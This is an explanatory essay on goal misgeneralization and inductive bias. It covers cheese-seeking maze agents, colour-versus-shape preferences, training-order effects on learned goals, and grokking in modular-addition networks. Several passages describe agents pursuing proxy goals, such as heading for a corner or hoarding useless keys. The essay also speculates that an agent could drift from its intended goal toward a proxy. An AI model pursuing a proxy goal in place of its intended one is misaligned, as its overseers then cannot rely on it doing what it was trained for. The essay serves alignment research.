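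A comment under the post argues that this result contradicts a common view, that training selects the policies that earn the most reward and inductive biases only break ties among them. If that were right, the 5 × 5 agent should have learned to seek the cheese, because "go to the corner" does not maximize reward in its training mazes. Another commenter doubts that anyone believes biases only break ties, since training would then nearly always produce networks that memorize their training data, but agrees that biases do more than that.

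The objection is stronger against the idea that goals compete during training than against the idea that policies do. A policy such as "head for the top right, then go to any cheese nearby" finds the cheese throughout the training region, where the agent had a perfect record, so it fits the training data as well as cheese-seeking does. But the network learned a mixture, rather than one goal from a short list of neatly defined ones. The result also counts against ranking goals by description length, because "go to the cheese" is shorter than that mixture.

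To find out when the agent goes for the cheese, Mini and colleagues ran it in 10,000 new mazes. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a fork. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always predicting "cheese" would be 71.4% accurate. A statistical model was 82.4% accurate using the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The agent was less likely to go for the cheese as any of these distances increased.

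The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Leaving it out reduced the model's accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the other two lowered it by less than one percentage point. In one maze described by Turner and colleagues, the agent makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another it refuses a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner. A commenter found this surprising because the network's convolutional layers apply the same filters to every part of the image.

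Turner and colleagues began their study of the network from shard theory, which holds that an agent has many goals and that different situations activate different ones. Under this theory, one can predict the active goal from the past rewards that the situation resembles. This agent had earned all its rewards near the top-right corner, and cheese attracted it most strongly there. Before the analysis, Turner and colleagues also predicted that straight-line distance to the cheese would matter even after allowing for the number of steps. An agent that only wanted its reward as soon as possible would care only about the number of steps.

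The evidence for this second prediction is weaker. The two distances are closely correlated. When Mini and colleagues repeated the analysis on 13 networks with training regions from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15, the expected effect appeared in only nine, while the effect of the distance between the cheese and the corner appeared in all 13. The networks with the two smallest regions never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares.

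About halfway through the 5 × 5 network, Mini and colleagues also found 11 channels, out of 128, whose activity tracks the position of the cheese. When they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was in a different place, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Raising a single activation, out of 32,768, was often enough to draw the agent to a chosen part of the maze.

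One commenter argued that such a channel might only encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is, and that editing it would not change what the agent wants. Moving the actual cheese also steered the agent better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. Belrose and Pope attribute to goal realists the idea of a single "goal slot", but this network has several parts that researchers can redirect towards a new target, and redirecting them works only some of the time.

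Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows how training history can matter when neither goal, here collecting keys or opening chests, is obviously simpler. An agent was rewarded for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and every one was worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys earned nothing.

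### Colour against shape

In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials. An obvious explanation is that colour is the simpler feature, because it is present in each pixel, while a network has to compute shape from several pixels.

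Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the agent in this test often chose the gem when it could not see the line. The game shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it, which made the line vanish in about half of the levels and the gem in about a fifth. Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version with small mazes, objects in pure colours, and shapes that stayed visible. Training an agent took 40 minutes of computation instead of 40 hours, so they could repeat it many times.

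In the first experiment, 100 agents were trained to reach a yellow line. Only the random seed differed between them, which set the initial weights and the training levels. A trained agent takes about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent that moves at random. Agents accidentally step on one object on the way to another about 20% of the time, so choosing an object 80% of the time counts as a full preference. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, though several had no preference and were just as competent. When the line was green instead of red, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still went for the gem.

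Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how the agent receives colours. An image consists of three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using the red grid, the green grid or both. If it uses only the green grid, it can't see a red line on a black background. Given a choice between that line and a yellow gem, it goes to the gem and appears to prefer colour. When the line is green, it looks the same to the agent as the yellow line from training, so the agent goes to the line and appears to prefer shape. An agent that uses only the red grid does the opposite in both tests, and neither agent has a general preference for colour or shape.

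To test this, they trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and measured how strongly each preferred a green line to a red one. This preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how often the agents chose the gem over the red line, which is good evidence for the explanation but leaves much of the variation unexplained. One agent preferred green lines to red lines and red lines to yellow gems, as if it had learned about both shape and colour. In another experiment, the agents trained on a red line against black, where the line is visible only in the red grid. They should all have preferred a yellow line to a red gem, because a yellow line looks the same as a red one in that grid. Instead they split about evenly between the two, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek do not know why.

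The backgrounds also affected the agents' choices. With the game's normal textures, few agents chose a red line over the gem but many chose a green one. With black backgrounds, this difference largely disappeared. The textures contain unequal amounts of red, green and blue, which may make objects easier to find in some grids than in others. If so, scenery unrelated to the reward influenced which goal the agents learned, and nobody could have predicted this by comparing descriptions of the two goals.

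The largest group had 512 agents trained to reach a white line, which is visible in all three grids. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested them on 11 pairs of objects and found several unusual agents. Only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another agent had no colour preference in any test, and a third did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

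When agents trained with different seeds learn different preferences, a theory like the one based on random weights could still correctly predict how common each preference is, even if it can't predict which one a particular agent will learn. Chance also matters less on some tasks, such as CoinRun, where agents with different seeds all learned to run right. But a developer who trains a single large model gets only one of the possible outcomes, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of one trained model's behaviour may not hold for a copy trained with another seed.

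### Training on one goal after another

Brown and Young aimed to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. Their mazes are 8 × 8 grids, and the goal is an object with one of three colours (red, blue or black) and one of four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring). The agent gains 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it. Each stage of training lasts 3 million steps and has one fixed goal object.

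Twelve agents went through a single training stage, one agent for each object. Copies of each then went through a second stage with one of the eight red or black objects as the goal, which produced 96 more agents. The main analysis covers these 108. For the modelling, Brown and Young added 190 agents whose mazes had contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward, for a total of 298.

In the tests, each maze contained two objects, and the researchers counted how often the agent reached each one first. They added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with every pair. The agents' rewards had never depended on which object in a pair they chose, so their choices might have been erratic.

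To check for consistency, Brown and Young gave every object a score $V$ for each agent, using the method behind chess ratings. The probability that the agent picks object A over object B then depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}$$

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. Apart from near-ties, 89.73% of these predictions were correct, averaged over the larger set of agents. A typical agent therefore ranked the objects fairly consistently, even though many of them were new to it.

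Some features affected these rankings much more than others. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Across the single-stage agents, shape usually mattered more than colour. The cross was the most salient feature. Black was the least salient, perhaps because the maze walls are also black.

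After training on a second goal, agents still valued features that belonged only to the first goal far more than comparable agents that had never trained on those features. For example, an agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage had given it no reward for either.

Early goals could also inhibit later ones. An agent trained on one red object and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. In the training curves, performance often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered, but in some cases it didn't drop, because the agent was already attracted to a feature of the new goal. This may explain the weaker preference for crosses, since an agent that goes to anything red will reach a red cross without learning what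 a cross is. The effect is related to gradient starvation, in which easily learned features suppress the learning of others.

### Calculating the effect of a training stage

Brown and Young propose a method called latent policy gradients, which stands in for the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, as many as there are features. Let $\phi$ be a list with a 1 for every feature an object has and a 0 for every other feature, and let $w$ be the list of ten numbers, the latent variables. The saliency matrix $S$ is a table that determines how strongly each latent variable affects the value of each feature. The value of an object is

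$$V(\phi) = \phi \cdot S w$$

These values give the probability of each choice, as the scores did, with a value of zero for reaching neither object. The method then simulates training by changing $w$ in small steps that make the agent more likely to reach its goal. On its own, this would raise the goal's value for ever. An extra term favours some randomness in the agent's choices, so the value instead settles at a target of $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the strength of that term. If a stage has no distractor and runs until the value settles, the new latent variables are

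$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - \phi_g \cdot S w}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi_g \rVert^2}\, S^{\top}\phi_g$$

where $\phi_g$ lists the features of the goal. The top of the fraction is the gap between the target and the value the goal already has. If there is no gap, nothing changes. Otherwise $w$ moves by the shortest route to a point where the goal has its target value, which in geometry is a projection onto a plane.

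As an invented example, suppose colours have a salience of 1 and shapes a salience of 2. Features do not affect each other, the target is 5, and every latent variable starts at zero. An agent trains on a red cross. The direction of change, $S^{\top}\phi_g$, is 1 for red and 2 for cross, and its squared length is 1 + 4 = 5. The gap to the target is also 5, so adding this direction once closes it, and the latent variables become 1 for red and 2 for cross. Multiplying each by its salience gives red a value of 1 and cross a value of 4.

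A feature with twice the salience ends up with four times the value, because a more salient feature's latent variable changes faster and also has a larger effect on behaviour. If the agent must choose between a blue cross, worth 4, and a red ring, worth 1, the difference in value is 3. Under the formula for choices, an agent that reaches one of the two has a probability of about 95% of reaching the blue cross.

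Next, the agent trains on a red ring. Red already gives this object a value of 1, so the gap is only 4. The update raises red from 1 to 1.8 and the ring from 0 to 3.2, and leaves the cross at 4.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Red ring only | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4 |

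This reproduces both effects in the experiments. The cross keeps its value, while the ring gets less than the 4 it would have had without the first stage. The agent would still choose a red cross over a red ring about 69% of the time, even though the red ring was its latest goal. Reversing the order of the stages reverses this preference. If the second goal had been a blue ring, which shares no feature with a red cross, the final values would have been the same in either order. Brown and Young likewise saw strong effects of order only between goals that shared a feature.

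Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. Once an animal has learned that a light signals food, it learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because it already expects the food. The equations of latent policy gradients closely resemble the Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard account of this kind of learning.

In the fitted model, features affect each other. For example, training on crosses lowers the value of rings, and training on diamonds raises the value of circles. Brown and Young interpret the product $SS^{\top}$ as a measure of how similar two objects are to the network. It has the same role as the neural tangent kernel in the theory of spectral bias. Salience is therefore also a kind of inductive bias, but researchers measure it for a particular network and for features such as "red" and "cross".

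### How well training history predicts preferences

The method has 57 adjustable settings, nearly all of them in the saliency matrix, and the same settings apply to all 298 agents. Brown and Young compared it with a version that ignores the order of the stages and one that considers only the last stage. They measured each one's error as the distance between its predicted probabilities and the agents' actual choices, where zero is a perfect prediction.

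| Method | Preferred object predicted correctly | Error on held-out training histories | Error on two-stage agents after fitting to single-stage agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87.71% | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignoring the order of stages | 87.10% | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Last stage only | 77.28% | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | – | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The last column is the hardest test, because the method had to predict the effect of a second stage after being fitted only to agents that hadn't gone through one. Its error was about half that of assigning equal chances. The error was lower still, at 0.154, when Brown and Young fitted the method to agents trained without distractors and tested it on agents trained with them. The percentages in the table are for the data used in the fitting, and they depend partly on how well the method predicts how often an agent reaches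 neither object. When Brown and Young left out that outcome, the full method's accuracy fell to 79.03%.

Including the first goal made these predictions much more accurate, but also including the order of the goals helped only slightly. On the main measure, ignoring the first stage lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points, and ignoring the order lowered it by 0.6 points. One reason order had so little effect is that 48 of the 96 two-stage agents trained without distractors had goals that shared no feature, and order hardly matters for those agents. Brown and Young also suggest that their model may not fully capture the effects of order.

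They conclude that the values of these agents are path dependent. In the stricter sense, path dependence means that values depend on the course of training, as distinct from the data. The evidence for that is weaker, because the method mostly needs a list of everything the agent has trained on, in any order. The results therefore give only limited support to Hubinger's scenario of high path dependence.

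### Which feature is simpler?

Colour won over shape in the original yellow-line experiment, but shape usually won in Brown and Young's experiments. If colour won the first time because it is simpler, its later losses need an explanation. Earlier studies of image classifiers, which Brown and Young cite, also found that convolutional networks tend to rely on shape more than colour. As with the usual explanation of CoinRun, we can't use "the simpler feature wins" to predict the result here without an independent measure of simplicity.

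Object size may explain part of the difference. In the original mazes, an object that remained visible took up only one to four coloured pixels, which left little shape to recognize. Brown and Young drew each square of the maze with 16 × 16 pixels. The networks and backgrounds also differed, and nobody has run the two experiments with only object size changed, so the cause is uncertain.

Even within one study, "colour" and "shape" are too broad to predict which feature an agent will prefer. In Brown and Young's fitted model, a feature's strength is its entry on the diagonal of $SS^{\top}$. The cross has a strength of 8.9, the ring and the plus 6.1 each, blue 4.8, red 4.5, the diamond 3.5 and black 1.6. Red is therefore weaker than the cross but stronger than the diamond, which fits the finding that the agent trained on a red cross preferred the shape while the agent trained on a red diamond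 preferred the colour.

Salience could explain as little as simplicity does if researchers inferred it from the same choices they wanted to explain. Brown and Young avoid this by fitting the saliency matrix to some agents and predicting the behaviour of others. But this requires training many similar agents and observing them in situations that distinguish between their possible goals. The method cannot derive a feature's salience from the architecture or the images, so it offers little help with the first model of a new kind, or with one too expensive to train repeatedly.

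Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. Their model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. This suits coloured shapes, but a goal such as "be honest unless it would endanger someone" may not break down this way. They trained only one agent for each combination of goals and distractors. The effect of chance on the overall patterns should average out across the many similar combinations, but any single agent may be unrepresentative, given how much the seed affected Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results.

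The length of training may also matter. Brown and Young note that some networks abandon an early solution if trained long enough, and that salience and earlier goals might have less influence on an agent trained for far more than 3 million steps per stage.

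## What grokking shows about the solution training settles on

Grokking is the best-known case of a network abandoning an early solution after long training. The network first memorizes its training examples and fails on all others, then much later starts to answer new examples correctly. Both solutions fit the training data, so the change must come from an inductive bias. Researchers have worked out in unusual detail what these networks learn. Their results help test the claims that training converges on one solution and that this solution is the low-frequency one, both of which matter for predicting goals.

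### Filling in tables

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to fill in missing entries in tables. Each table gives the result of an operation for every pair of symbols, as a multiplication table does. Many of the operations used modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 5 is 3 modulo 12.

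In the best-known run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got almost all of that half right within 1,000 training steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalizing until 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to get nearly everything right.

The delay was longer with less training data. On a table of ways to reorder five objects, with 25–30% of the entries used for training, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the typical delay by 40–50%. With much more data, accuracy on the training entries and the held-out entries rose more or less together. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights towards zero throughout training, more than halved the data needed to generalize compared with most other changes to the training method.

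The networks did not learn x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 within 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. They did learn "divide x by y if y is odd, otherwise subtract y from x", which takes at least as long to state. A rule's length in ordinary notation was therefore a poor guide to whether a network would learn it.

Delayed generalization also occurs on data other than tables and in models other than transformers. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on tables like these. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it even in linear regression. The delay alone therefore reveals little about the biases of neural networks, and the solution they reach is more informative.

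### A circuit made of waves

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113. It had trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it generalized after about 10,000 passes through this training set. The network received each number as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries with a 1 in that number's position and 0s everywhere else, so the input format didn't indicate that 5 comes after 4.

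The network learned to place the numbers around a circle. For a frequency $k$, it represents the inputs $a$ and $b$ by the sines and cosines of $wa$ and $wb$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and $p$ is the modulus. It then combines them using the trigonometric identities

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

which turn addition into rotation. Finally, it gives every possible answer $c$ a score, summed over a few frequencies:

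$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

Every cosine in this sum reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer. At wrong answers, the cosines take different values and partly cancel.

Take $p = 7$, $a = 3$ and $b = 5$. The sum is 8, so the correct answer is 1. With the single frequency $k = 1$, answer 1 scores $\cos(2\pi) = 1$ and answer 2 scores $\cos(12\pi/7) = 0.62$. More frequencies widen the gap:

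| Frequencies | 0 | 1 (correct) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With a modulus of 113, a single wave of frequency 1 would give the neighbouring wrong answers a score of 0.998, too close to the correct answer's score of 1 to distinguish them reliably. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −2.

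Several tests support this account. A weighted sum of the five waves explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 each responded almost entirely to a single frequency. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output sharply increased the network's error. The error fell by 70% when the researchers kept only those five, so the rest of the output was mostly left over from memorizing.

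### Sparse in frequency but not low

A modulus of 113 gives 56 distinct nonzero frequencies, and four of the network's five are in the upper half of that range. This doesn't conflict with a spectral bias towards low frequencies, because "low" has no meaning for these inputs.

With a modulus of 7, the wave with $k = 3$ oscillates three times across the numbers in their usual order, from 0 to 6. If the numbers are instead ordered 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2, adding 5 modulo 7 each time, the same wave oscillates once. This reordering amounts to renaming every number $x$ as $3x$ modulo 7. Addition works the same way under the new names because $3(a+b) = 3a + 3b$. When the modulus is prime, a renaming of this kind can turn any nonzero frequency into any other.

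One-hot inputs carry no information about which naming of the symbols is the original. All one-hot vectors are equally far apart, so 3 is no closer to 4 than to 90, and the random initial weights for every symbol come from the same distribution. Averaged over random seeds and random training sets, frequency 1 therefore has no advantage over frequency 52. The theory of very wide networks gives the same result. On the complete table, the neural tangent kernel has the same eigenvalue for the wave $\cos(2\pi k(a+b)/p)$ for every nonzero $k$, so such a network fits all these waves at the same rate.

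*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) uses this renaming to compare neurons. After the renaming, every neuron that responds to a single frequency has frequency 1, and neurons from quite different networks look alike. Each neuron computes a smooth function, but only with respect to an order that the network had to discover in training.

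Human judgements of simplicity can also change when symbols are renamed. People find division modulo 97 much harder than subtraction, but Power and colleagues' networks needed about the same amount of data to learn either. Division of nonzero numbers modulo 97 has the same table as subtraction modulo 96 once the symbols are renamed.

Renaming cannot change how many frequencies a network uses. A solution with five waves is sparse under any of these namings, so sparsity is a better candidate than low frequency for the relevant kind of simplicity. But even sparsity depends on the architecture. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus in networks that learn their own representation of the inputs or have more than one hidden layer. A network with one hidden layer and fixed one-hot inputs learns all the frequencies, so it is sparse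 only within each neuron, which still specializes in a single frequency.

### Why generalization comes late

Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies that the trained network uses back through training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized its examples without using these frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the Fourier circuit formed and gradually took over from memorization on the training examples, while the error on held-out pairs stayed high. That error dropped suddenly only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorized solution. The network's mechanism therefore changed for about 8,000 passes while the usual measures of performance hardly moved.

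Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the delay by how much weight each solution needs. Training with weight decay minimizes

$$\text{prediction error} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the overall size of the weights and $\alpha$ is the strength of the decay. A network that already gets every training example right can still reduce the first term by becoming more confident, which requires larger weights and so raises the second. The more efficient circuit, meaning the one that gives higher scores for the same size of weights, gains ground in this trade-off. Grokking occurs if the general circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one but slower to learn.

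The theory also gives a reason why the circuits differ in efficiency. A memorizing circuit has to store every new training example, while a general circuit already handles it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorizing takes one unit of weight per example and the general circuit takes 1,800 units in total. Memorizing then needs less weight than the general circuit with 1,000 examples and more with 4,000. The two need the same weight at 1,800 examples, which is the critical dataset size.

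To check the premise, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorized, and others on enough real data to produce almost purely general circuits. The weight needed for a given score rose with the number of examples in the memorizing networks and stayed flat in the others. They then predicted that a network that had grokked would go back to memorizing if it continued training on too small a subset of the data. It did, and they named this ungrokking. Accuracy on the rest of the table fell from very high to near zero as the subset shrank past a threshold. The strength of weight decay had almost no effect on this threshold, as they had also predicted.

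Near the threshold, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. In at least six of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, accuracy on new pairs rose late and stopped at a middling level, 83% in the example shown. Efficiency also varied considerably between random seeds, perhaps because some sets of frequencies are more efficient than others.

A rival account explains grokking by spectral bias. Zhou, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *A rationale from frequency perspective for grokking in training neural network*, trained a network on the wave sin 6x using 65 points, 30 of them chosen because slower waves have almost the same values as sin 6x there. The network's output first resembled sin x, and its error on new points rose. Much later, it fitted sin 6x. With 65 evenly spaced points, or with 1,000 points, the delay disappeared.

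The same sequence occurred with parity, which Xu and colleagues' network had failed to learn from a smaller sample. A network trained on half of the cases first fitted low-frequency patterns that were in the sample only by chance, and later classified all the held-out cases correctly.

This account predicts that grokking will appear, even without weight decay, wherever the training sample misrepresents the frequencies in the full data. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation may not apply to tables of symbols, the setting where grokking was first found. The renaming argument suggests this is because, with one-hot inputs, there is no low-frequency wave for the network to learn first and be misled by.

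*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang et al., 2026) explains how the frequencies arise, using networks with one hidden layer and a modulus of 23. At the start of training, a neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. Suppose the wave with frequency $w$ is shifted sideways by a phase $\varphi$ in the input weights and $\psi$ in the output weights. If the neuron adds $\cos(wa+\varphi)$ to $\cos(wb+\varphi)$ and squares the result, one of the terms it produces is $\cos(w(a+b)+2\varphi)$. The output weights match this term best when $\psi = 2\varphi$, so the mismatch is $D = 2\varphi - \psi$.

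While the weights are small, the frequencies in a neuron grow independently of one another. Let $A$ and $B$ be the sizes of one frequency's wave in the input and output weights. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = 2pAB\cos D, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = pA^2\cos D$$

and $D$ shrinks towards zero. Growth is fastest for waves that are already large and well aligned, so small initial differences become decisive. Suppose two frequencies start perfectly aligned, with $A = \sqrt{2}B$ in both, and the waves of one are 10% larger. By the time that one has grown 100-fold, the other has grown only 10-fold, and a lead of 10% has become a factor of 11.

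Someone who knows a neuron's initial weights can predict which frequency it will end up with, without assuming any general preference among frequencies. The derivation assumes small initial weights, a squaring activation function and training on the complete table, but the researchers also saw neurons settle on single frequencies in networks with ReLUs.

To study grokking, He and colleagues trained a network on 75% of the table with weight decay. At first, it got a held-out pair right only if it had seen the same two numbers in the other order, and several frequencies were growing in each neuron. Weight decay then pruned all but one frequency in each neuron, the remaining one kept growing, and accuracy on new pairs rose. The overall size of the weights was still increasing during the first part of this rise, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' network it was already falling as the circuit formed.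 The explanation that a network generalizes because its weights shrink overall therefore does not fit both cases.

The accounts differ most clearly over what should happen without weight decay. Circuit efficiency, as stated, gives no reason for a network to switch from memorizing to the general solution in that case, and Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without some form of regularization. But Power and colleagues saw grokking without weight decay in their million-step run, and Zhou and colleagues produced delayed generalization on MNIST without it, with unusually large initial weights. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, and suspect that gradient descent itself pushes in the same direction as weight decay, but more weakly. Their explanation is still the best tested for modular addition, because they used it to predict ungrokking before anyone had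 reported it. The account of He and colleagues is largely compatible with it, because it describes how individual neurons change while weight decay favours the general solution.

### Different algorithms for the same sums

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that a small change in architecture could change the algorithm a network learns. Transformers use attention, which sets how much information they take from each position in the input. The paper compared ordinary transformers with ones whose attention was fixed to treat all positions equally. Both kinds learned addition modulo 59 perfectly and placed the numbers around circles.

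By their analysis, the ordinary transformer used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described, which they call the clock. It requires the network to multiply waves together, and attention makes this possible. The transformer with fixed attention used another algorithm, the pizza, which averages the two points on the circle. The average lies inside the circle, on a line whose direction depends only on $a+b$, and the network can read off this direction using absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs. For each frequency, the score is then

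$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right)\right| \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

The extra factor makes the network less confident when the two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, because their average falls near the centre. For example, 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1 modulo 7. With $k = 1$, a clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 in each case, while a pizza gives it 1, 0.62 and 0.22 respectively.

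The difference also showed when the researchers removed all but the three main circles from each network. The ordinary transformer still got every sum right, while the one with fixed attention fell to 91.4%. With a single circle, the fixed-attention network got 32.8% right and failed completely at certain differences between $a$ and $b$. Zhong and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of attention in varying proportions and found a fairly sharp boundary between the algorithms. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention before they switched to the clock.

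Many networks fitted neither description. Of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% met Zhong and colleagues' standard for arranging the numbers in a circle, and of those with two to four layers, 12% or less did. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for future work.

Researchers now dispute whether the clock and the pizza are really different. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded a clock network and a pizza network from Zhong and colleagues and examined all the neurons of one frequency together. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the same flat disc, the shape expected of a pizza. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two kinds of attention gave nearly identical patterns of neuron activity. They conclude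 that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a different shape, a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), in networks that receive the representations of the two numbers, $a$ and $b$, side by side instead of added together. The neurons in these networks respond about equally strongly whatever the difference between $a$ and $b$. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same family of solutions, since flattening the torus in a certain way gives the disc.

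Whether training converges on one solution therefore depends on how detailed the description is. McCracken and colleagues compare this to a standard search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. In their broad description, all these networks combine several frequencies, each of which narrows down the answer. In a more detailed description, the architecture still affects the representation and the network's confidence about particular sums.

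Two networks can agree on outputs without sharing a mechanism. If both fill in the whole table correctly, we can't tell from their answers whether they would fail in the same way after damage. It is also hard to establish the mechanism by looking inside. The reanalysis of the networks in the paper on clocks and pizzas came two and a half years after the paper, even though the networks are tiny and mathematicians completely understand the task. For networks trained to combine permutations, *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis by Nanda and colleagues, but McCracken and colleagues report that a later group examined networks trained in the same way and found a different mechanism.

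### From sums to goals

Hubinger cited grokking as a reason to think that similar training runs reach the same solution. Modular addition supports him on outputs, because networks with different random seeds all learn the correct addition table. However, these networks use different frequencies to compute it, and He and colleagues trace such differences to the initial weights. This variation is harmless in arithmetic because the table covers every possible input, so networks that get every entry right always give the same answers.

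An agent can always meet situations unlike those in training, and held-out examples may not show which goal it has learned. In grokking experiments, a held-out sum has one right answer, so we can use it to tell whether a network has learned the rule or memorized the training examples. But on a new CoinRun level with the coin in its usual place, an agent succeeds whether it has learned to "run right" or "get the coin". Both are therefore general solutions in the sense that matters for grokking.

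In Varma and colleagues' theory, a network switches from memorizing to generalizing because a memorizing circuit must change with each new example, which makes it less efficient as the dataset grows. But an agent that runs right needs no change to handle another level with the coin at the end. More such levels therefore don't make the proxy less efficient, and there is no critical dataset size at which the intended goal overtakes it. This would explain why even Shah and colleagues' huge pool of levels did not help.

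Efficiency could still influence which of two goals a network learns. The theory predicts that weight decay would favour the goal that needs smaller weights to produce equally confident actions. Longer training would then lead to the intended goal only if that goal needed the smaller weights. In modular addition, the efficient solution is also the correct one, but the researchers chose a task with a regular rule and no rival rule that fits the training data equally well. If two goals needed weights of about the same size, the network might learn a mixture, as networks did in semi-grokking, or the random seed might determine which goal it learns. The maze agents showed both patterns, though nobody measured the efficiency of their goals.

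Ungrokking shows that a network can lose a general rule without seeing a counterexample, because later training omits the examples that had made the alternative less efficient. If goals behave the same way, an agent that had learned the intended goal from varied situations could drift towards a more efficient proxy when later training no longer distinguished the two. This is an extrapolation, because none of the ungrokking experiments involved goals.

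Varma and colleagues expect efficiency and learning speed to matter in realistic networks too, but not to produce such clean transitions. Their explanation requires one group of circuits that memorizes and another that generalizes, with nothing in between. A language model combines many circuits, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and other tasks, that vary widely in efficiency and learning speed.

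Their method suggests an experiment. Researchers could train some agents on levels that reward only seeking the coin and others on levels that reward only running right, then compare how large the weights must be for each behaviour to reach the same level of confidence. With the measure of simplicity fixed in advance, they could then check whether agents trained on levels that reward both behaviours learn the one that needs smaller weights.

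## How much data overturns a preference for the simpler rule

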